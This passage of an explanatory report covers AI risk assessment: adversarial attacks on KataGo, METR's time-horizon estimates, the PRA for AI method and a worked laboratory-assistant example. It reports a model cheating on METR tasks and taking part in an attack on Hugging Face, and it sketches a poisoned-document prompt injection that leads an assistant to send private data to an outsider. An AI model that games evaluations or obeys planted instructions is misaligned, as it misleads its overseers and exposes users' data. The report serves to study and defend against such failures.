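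The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, and newer models are likely to know more and may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher exam scores would help real users or only widen the gap. The participants were also not ill, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms either more carefully or less carefully. The lesson that should last longest is that an assessor who wants to know how a system affects people has to include people in at least some of the tests, as the biology trial did with its beginners.

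### Weaknesses that appear only when someone looks for them

Some weaknesses appear so rarely in ordinary use that neither average scores nor trials with typical users would reveal them. The clearest example comes from the board game Go, which computer programs have played far better than any human for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program.

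A second program, the adversary, trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and it could use KataGo's neural network to predict the reply to any move it was considering. Its goal was to beat this one opponent, whether or not it learned to play Go well.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then blocked the trick with a rule against early passing and trained another adversary. The new adversary exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing all of it. KataGo apparently didn't recognise the danger until it was too late.

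The adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of play. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, it lost 72 percent of the time. Yet amateurs beat the adversary by playing normally. Human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself, which should have exposed any weakness that its own style of play could exploit. A profile based on its results against people or other programs would have shown no weakness. Finding the weakness took a search aimed specifically at KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train it.

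### Repairs that work only against the last attack

A weakness may be hard to fix even once it is known. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence by adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training games. The improved KataGo became good at beating the original adversary. But a new adversary with a larger ring won 56 percent of games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary learned an unrelated trick in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not legally recapture. This adversary won 91 percent of games against a slightly older version of KataGo, which was playing at a lower but still superhuman level.

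For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, usually with ease. But a new adversary that had not trained against the intermediate versions still beat it in 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move. Training this adversary used less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defended program. It also used a form of the ring attack.

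The last defence was to replace the program's neural network with a different kind, in case the old design made rings hard to recognise. The new program played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks. The researchers think the most likely remaining cause is training by self-play, since a program that only plays against copies of itself may never need to learn what a different opponent would exploit.

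The defences stopped the known attacks and made new ones harder to carry out when KataGo had plenty of time to search. But anyone who tested the repaired program only against the original attack would have wrongly concluded that the weakness was gone. To people, the different rings look like minor variations on one idea, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them, but the programs seem to have learned each variation separately.

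So in the two-way test, a laboratory repair may be narrower than it appears. Suppose a developer trains an agent to recognise one company's computers as real, then reruns the incident in which it attacked them. If the agent no longer attacks, the developer has shown that its failure to recognise those computers as real was necessary for the harm. To show that the agent's judgement is now sound, the developer would need new attempts to make it fail, preferably by people who don't know how the repair works.

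How much such a search matters depends on who will use the system. Go is an unusual setting because one side only looks for the other's mistakes and can practise against an exact copy. A warehouse program that nobody wants to trick may never face an equivalent of the ring attack. A chatbot that millions of people can question is in a situation closer to KataGo's. An agent can also reach a rare weakness without an opponent if a broken task keeps it trying new things long enough.

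### When a system cheats on the test

Measuring a strength can be as difficult as finding a weakness. METR summarises an AI agent's abilities by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the agent completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

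The way testers score cheating can greatly change a model's results. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails the other three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40 percent and its time horizon is shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is longer. If the testers discard the three cheating attempts, the rate is four out of seven, or 57 percent.

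None of these choices is clearly right. A model that cheats may have been able to do the task properly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding a flaw in the test as if it were the skill the test was meant to measure. Leaving out such attempts assumes the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, although it may have cheated because they were too hard.

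The difficulty is that the score mixes the model's ability with its disposition to cheat. For someone deciding whether to let the model work alone for a week, the cheating may matter more than the time horizon. Testers can separate the two by reporting the time horizon under each rule, along with the share of runs in which the model cheated and what it did.

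## Turning a profile into risk scenarios

A capability profile shows where a system is strong and where it is weak, but not what could go wrong as a result. To identify the risks, an assessor has to describe particular accidents and judge how likely and serious each one is. Nuclear engineers do this with *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which they work out which sequences of events could damage a reactor's core, estimate how probable each sequence is, and put safeguards at the critical steps. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the method to AI, including a search for harmful combinations of strengths and weaknesses.

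In the adaptation, Wisakanto and colleagues start from the AI system's properties. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but nobody can divide a language model into parts like these.

### Searching for combinations

They sort the properties into four groups. *Capabilities* are what the system can do, and *domain knowledge* is the information it has about risky subjects such as computer security. *Affordances* are the access, tools and settings that let it act. *Impact domains* are the people, institutions and ecosystems it could harm. In the Cruise accident, pulling over was a capability, the freedom to move without anyone's approval was an affordance, and the pedestrian was the impact domain.

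In *bottleneck analysis*, the assessor imagines one property at the highest level the system could plausibly reach and leaves everything else unchanged, then repeats this for other properties. For the storage agent, the assessor could imagine much greater skill at changing files but the same poor judgement about ownership. Locks would then no longer protect other departments. This covers half of the two-way test, since it compares a strong agent with an ordinary one. But it identifies only new harms that an improvement makes possible. The assessor would have to ask separately which harms better judgement would prevent.

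In *competence-incompetence analysis*, the assessor looks for harms from success, harms from failure, and harms that need both. The assessor can also fill in a matrix of pairs of properties, asking whether each pair opens a new route to harm, makes an existing risk larger, or changes the kind of risk. If so, the assessor writes a new scenario. There are too many combinations of three or more properties to check one by one, so Wisakanto and colleagues suggest drawing those from known and imagined threats.

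The matrix is optional. The method's spreadsheet offers eleven protocols of different depth, and only five include the matrix. *The PRA for AI Workbook Tool*, the project's web page, recommends one of those five for a standard assessment.

### Connecting a property to a harm

Once assessors have identified a suspicious property or pair of properties, they write out the steps that could lead from it to harm. In *forward chaining*, they start from the system and repeatedly ask what could happen next. Suppose an assistant can add outside documents to its own reference library. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant files it. Later, the assistant retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends private data to an outsider.

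*Backward chaining* starts from a harm and works back to what must have happened first. In the leaked data example, somebody outside received the data, so the assistant must have been able to send them and must have had a reason to. This method keeps the analysis focused on harms that matter, and it can reveal causes that nobody would find by starting from a list of the system's abilities.

Wisakanto and colleagues also list ways a harm can grow or spread along the chain. One is accumulation, where many small harms add up to a large one. Another is correlation, where many copies of a system make related decisions. For example, a chatbot might give the same false statistic to everyone who uses it.

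### Scoring a scenario

Each scenario gets a severity level from 1 to 6. The levels cover several kinds of damage, including deaths, financial losses and environmental harm.

| Severity | Deaths | Example of comparable harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | A $20 million theft |
| 2. Tragic | 20 or more | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 or more | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War |
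| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million or more | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | A third world war |

The boundaries come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it. The boundary between levels 1 and 2 is 21, rounded to 20. The next two are 21 × 34 = 714 and 714 × 55 = 39,270. Each level covers a wider range than the one below it. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern because they expect that harms from AI can cascade from local incidents to threats to civilisation.

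Assessors then choose a band for the chance of a harm that severe within a fixed period, such as a year. Most bands span a factor of ten, from "1 in 10 or more likely" down to "between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million". The lowest band is for events rarer than 1 in a trillion, so the published scale doesn't cover chances between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million.

A lookup table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. This part of it covers the example below:

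| Chance during the period | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

When several scenarios concern the same group of properties, the final report card shows the highest risk level among them, because an average could nearly hide a dangerous scenario. If one scenario is at level 4 and eleven are at level 1, the average is only 1.25. Teams follow a similar rule when they disagree. Members make separate estimates, compare their reasoning and revise. If they still disagree, the team keeps the highest estimate.

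### The measured profile of a laboratory assistant

A laboratory assistant is a good worked example because researchers have already measured how well models recognise laboratory dangers. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on safety in biology, chemistry and physics laboratories, using 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 descriptions of realistic laboratory scenes. Models had to list four kinds of hazard for each scene. In a separate test, they had to predict the consequences of a particular unsafe action. GPT-4o drafted much of the material, and human experts checked it.

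| Test | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (text only) | 86.6% | GPT-4o |
| Predicting consequences | 85.9% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Identifying hazards | 67.9% | GPT-4o-mini |

Models did best at listing common hazards, averaging about 70 percent. They averaged 53 percent on hazards from improper operation, meaning what could go wrong if someone did the work incorrectly. The ability to identify these hazards is especially important for an assistant that writes instructions for other people.

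The consequences test gives the unsafe action in the question, while the hazards test requires the model to identify the danger itself. The gap in results suggests that models can explain a good deal about laboratory accidents but don't always mention a danger without being asked, much as Opus 4.7 rarely raised authorisation unprompted. Part of the gap may also come from the format, because writing a complete list is harder than explaining one event.

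In one scene, students heat flammable solvents in open containers. GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned the risk of fire but left out burns from hot containers and the effects of breathing the vapour. Zhou, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in other scenes, where models concentrated on the most dramatic hazard and neglected the rest.

GPT-4o-mini scored highest on hazards partly because it wrote longer lists. When every model had to give exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini overtook it. A busy researcher may not read to the end of a long list, so the benchmark may overstate how many warnings would have any effect.

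All these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a starting point for an example and do not describe current assistants. An assessor would have to repeat the test on the version in use. A newer model is not necessarily better, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse at predicting consequences than the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. However, those are neighbouring versions, and the pattern could be different over several generations.

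The benchmark doesn't measure how well a model plans experiments. Suppose, for this example, that separate tests have shown that the assistant does this very well.

### From the profile to an accident

Suppose a university gives this assistant to its researchers. The assistant plans procedures and answers questions, and people do all the physical work. Before estimating anything, the assessor records the model's version, the tools it can use, the period the assessment covers (here one year) and any assumptions, for example that researchers are free to reject a plan.

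The assessor should examine the combination of strong planning and weak hazard recognition. The published list of properties has no entry for hazard recognition, so the assessor has to add one. The closest entry is "world model richness", which includes anticipating the physical effects of actions.

This pair is dangerous because the plans work. In the biology trial, wrong advice often made an experiment fail, which ended the attempt. Here the advice is good enough for the procedure to reach its dangerous stage, and every success gives the researcher a reason to trust the next plan. Forward chaining could produce this pathway:

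1. A researcher asks for a procedure outside their own specialty.
2. The assistant writes a workable plan that leaves out a serious hazard.
3. The researcher doesn't notice the omission.
4. The laboratory's safety check doesn't catch it either.
5. The missing precaution leads to an accident.
6. Somebody dies.

Working backwards from the death shows that the precaution was missing because the safety form didn't mention the hazard. If the researcher had also asked the assistant to draft the form, the same gap would appear in both the plan and the form meant to check it. A single weakness can then defeat two safeguards that seem separate.

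People use models in roughly this way. In a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, Zhou, Yang and colleagues found that more than 10 percent regularly used language models to design experiments or fill in the details. More than 30 percent at least moderately trusted the models' suggestions.

### Estimating the risk

The severity scale starts at one death or $10 million of damage, so most laboratory accidents, even ones with serious injuries, fall below it. A university would need a finer scale for its own use. This example covers only a single death, which is severity level 1.

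The assessor chooses a likelihood band by estimating how likely each step is, given that the earlier steps have happened. All the figures here are invented, but the second is close to the share of hazards that the best model missed.

| Step | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar procedures with a serious hazard, tried in a year | 1,000 |
| The plan omits the hazard | 0.3 |
| The researcher doesn't notice | 0.1 |
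| The safety check misses it too | 0.5 |
| The omission leads to an accident | 0.01 |
| The accident kills somebody | 0.1 |

Multiplying these gives 0.015, or a 1.5 percent chance of a death in a year. That falls between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, so the risk level is 4. If the safety form were written by somebody who had not seen the assistant's answer, the check might miss only a tenth of omissions instead of half. The chance of a death would then be 0.3 percent and the risk level 3. The assessment already shows an easy way to reduce the risk, which is to keep the assistant away from the form.

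The same accident could have a worse outcome. If one fatal accident in a hundred killed 20 people or more, the chance of that outcome would be 0.015 percent. It would have a severity level of 2 and a risk level of 3, so the report card would still show 4.

Real records can help estimate the probabilities of some steps. Zhou, Yang and colleagues cite a federal count of 57 deaths and 227 serious injuries from accidental chemical releases in the United States between April 2020 and July 2024. About one in five of those people died. Most of these releases happened outside university laboratories, and the count doesn't include procedures that went well, so it can't be used to calculate an accident rate. But it suggests that 0.1 is not absurd for the last step. Even if the true figure were 0.2, the likelihood band would stay the same.

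### Applying the two-way test

The test needs estimates for a planner of ordinary ability and for an assistant with sound hazard recognition. Suppose researchers with an ordinary planner would try only 200 of the 1,000 procedures and drop the rest or take them to a specialist. Suppose also that fixing the weak hazard recognition would reduce omissions from 30 percent of plans to 3 percent. The table shows expected deaths per year if 1,000 similar universities used each version.

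| Invented figures | Weak hazard recognition | Sound hazard recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Strong planning | 15 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary planning | 3 | 0.3 |

The interaction contrast is 15 − 1.5 − 3 + 0.3 = 10.8. Removing the strength alone or repairing the weakness alone would prevent well over half of the deaths, so the scenario counts as a critical mismatch.

The least certain assumption behind this conclusion is how many procedures people would abandon. If they would still try 600 with an ordinary planner, the lower left figure would be 9 instead of 3. That is more than half of 15, so most of the deaths would happen even without strong planning. The university would then mainly need to fix the weakness itself, and limiting the assistant's planning would help much less. The estimate also leaves out accidents specialists would have doing the work themselves.

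Across 1,000 universities, the chance of at least one death a year would rise from 1.5 percent at a single university to near certainty, but the risk level would stay at 4. If the assessor treats all the deaths in a year as one harm, the chance of 20 or more is about one in eight, assuming the accidents are independent. A harm of that size has severity level 2, and because its chance is above 1 in 10, the risk level is 5. A university assessing only its own laboratories would have no reason to make this calculation, but the company that supplies the assistant would.

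### A test of both abilities together

A joint test could check the early steps without putting anyone in danger. The testers would choose procedures with a serious hazard that is easy to overlook. Researchers unfamiliar with a procedure would use the assistant to plan it and complete a safety form, but nobody would carry it out. The testers would then count how often the final plan and form both lacked the necessary precaution.

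Testers would use four versions of the assistant, one for each cell of the table. An older model could be the ordinary planner. For the repair, testers could give the assistant a specialist's list of hazards before it writes its plan. They would also record which procedures people decided not to attempt, because the two-way test depends most on this data.

The instructions should not mention that the study is about safety, because the assistant and the researchers would then look for hazards more carefully than usual. The testers should also count a warning as useful only if the researcher acts on it. Otherwise an assistant could score well by attaching the same long list of warnings to every plan.

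Giving the assistant safety documents may not be enough to fix the problem. When Zhou, Yang and colleagues let models retrieve safety material before answering, most did worse, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The team suspects that general advice distracted the models from the details of the scene. Further training was more promising. A small Llama model trained on part of the benchmark nearly matched DeepSeek-R1 at identifying hazards, although its training questions were much like those in the test.

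With the invented figures, 1.5 percent of plans, or about three in 200, would get past both the researcher and the form with the hazard still missing. Even if testers saw no such case in 300 plans, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A study of this size can show whether an estimate is wrong by a factor of ten but can't support a precise figure. Estimates of the chance that an omission leads to an accident would have to come from incident records and experts.

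### Choosing among the pairs

The example began with a pair that looked suspicious, but a real assessor has to find that pair. With 20 abilities, any of them could be the strength and any of the other 19 the weakness, which makes 20 × 19 = 380 pairs. Assessing each pair for an hour would take more than nine working weeks. Wisakanto and colleagues list more than 40 properties of the system itself, which would make over 1,500 pairs.

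Their recommended protocol reduces the work by having assessors score ten broad groups of properties instead of each individual property. But autonomy, persistence and situational awareness all belong to one group, "Agency", so an assessor who only compared groups with one another could miss the combination behind several of the security-testing incidents. The protocol does tell assessors to consider the individual properties within each group, which should help if they do it carefully.

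A measured profile can also shorten the list. If 5 of the 20 abilities are unusually strong and 4 are unusually weak, only 20 pairs combine a strength with a weakness. For each pair, the assessor can ask whether using the strength safely depends on the weak ability. Planning laboratory work safely depends on recognizing hazards, but probably not on converting time zones. Working backward from the worst harms can then add pairs that the profile missed.

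This shortcut works only if the profile is accurate, and KataGo's would have shown no weakness. Assessors should therefore also spend some time on pairs of abilities that look safe in the profile.

### Where the method depends on judgement

Assessors might also misclassify a mismatch. To help them write scenarios, Wisakanto and colleagues provide a table of examples for each severity level. The published excerpt, which covers reasoning, has rows for competence and incompetence but none for combinations of the two. Yet one entry under incompetence describes a system that is "otherwise highly capable", governs large parts of the economy and sometimes misunderstands its goals. That is a combination, because the misunderstandings would matter far less if nobody had trusted the system with the economy. An assessor who saw only the incompetence might recommend better training and never consider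 limiting the system's authority.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge how much the estimates depend on judgement. They compare nine ways of assessing AI and rate their own low on objectivity but high on covering threats to society. They warn that assessors struggle to tell very small probabilities apart, and that the supplied examples may narrow what people imagine. Writing down the evidence and assumptions for each step at least lets others challenge them.

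Choosing the highest reasonable estimate guards against complacency, but the overestimates multiply if a team applies the rule to each step of a scenario. Overestimating each of five steps by a factor of three makes the result 243 times too high, which is more than two bands, whereas overestimating the whole scenario by a factor of three moves the result by one band at most.

The report card also depends on how assessors divide up the risk. The laboratory scenario covers every serious hazard that the assistant might omit. Suppose an assessor instead wrote ten scenarios, one for each of ten equally likely hazards. Each would have a 0.15 percent chance of causing a death and a risk level of 3. The highest level would fall from 4 to 3, although the laboratories would be as dangerous as before. The spreadsheet also produces a table that counts the scenarios in each band. That table would include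 all ten, but the report card's headline would not show how many there were.

Another problem arises if assessors use AI to write the scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend this as one source of ideas, as long as people select from the results. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, points out that two tables of possible failures can look identical even if experts thought independently about one and only edited an AI system's draft of the other. If people only edit, the analysis can't be much better than the draft. For the laboratory assistant, assessors would be relying on a model to list hazards in order to find out whether models overlook hazards. Assessors should record which scenarios people thought of before they saw any AI suggestions.

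Experts in other high-risk industries reviewed the method and liked its step-by-step pathways and its attention to both competence and incompetence. They asked for practice exercises so that assessors could calibrate their estimates before starting. The 2025 paper describes an early version of the spreadsheet, 0.9.1-alpha, that users had only begun to test. It contains no completed assessment of a real model, though Wisakanto and colleagues planned to publish case studies later. The paper therefore can't show whether two teams assessing the same system would arrive at similar risk levels.

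### Safety frameworks and single thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks typically set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities, such as Anthropic's two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. This approach suits abilities that are dangerous on their own. The laboratory assistant would never reach such a threshold, even if its planning kept improving and more people came to rely on it, because planning ordinary experiments is what people want it to do.

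In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues made a broader form of this criticism, arguing that the frameworks used coarse categories, concentrated on misuse and particular technical abilities, and overlooked how abilities interact and how systems interact. They also objected that developers mostly compared what a model could already do with milestones chosen in advance. Companies revise these documents often, so the criticism may not apply to every current version, but readers can check a given version for these specific problems.

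The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide for developers. According to Wisakanto and colleagues, its third draft included steps for analysing large-scale risks, deciding which risks are acceptable and reporting on a model's safety. They offer their method as a way to carry out these steps because they think regulations and standards give too little practical guidance on finding hazards and estimating risk. Such steps can cover combinations of strengths and weaknesses, but only if developers look for them in their analysis.

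A framework could address a mismatch by making one threshold depend on another. For example, once an assistant's planning passed a certain level, the developer could release it for laboratory use only if it passed the joint test or if someone else wrote the list of hazards. A storage agent that could get past locks might have to show that it leaves other departments' files alone before it could work unsupervised. Because this test would measure the agent's behaviour, it would also catch an agent that recognises who owns the files and deletes them anyway. The requirement would have to state an acceptable failure rate and a minimum number of trials, since one success is weak evidence of reliability.

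Developers would also need to repeat the assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest doing so after a major update, when someone finds a new way to exploit the system, or when a warning measure changes suddenly. The gap between the two abilities is a useful warning measure for a critical mismatch. If an update improved the assistant's planning and left its hazard recognition unchanged, an ordinary benchmark report would show only progress, but the wider gap would give the assessor a reason to run the joint test again.
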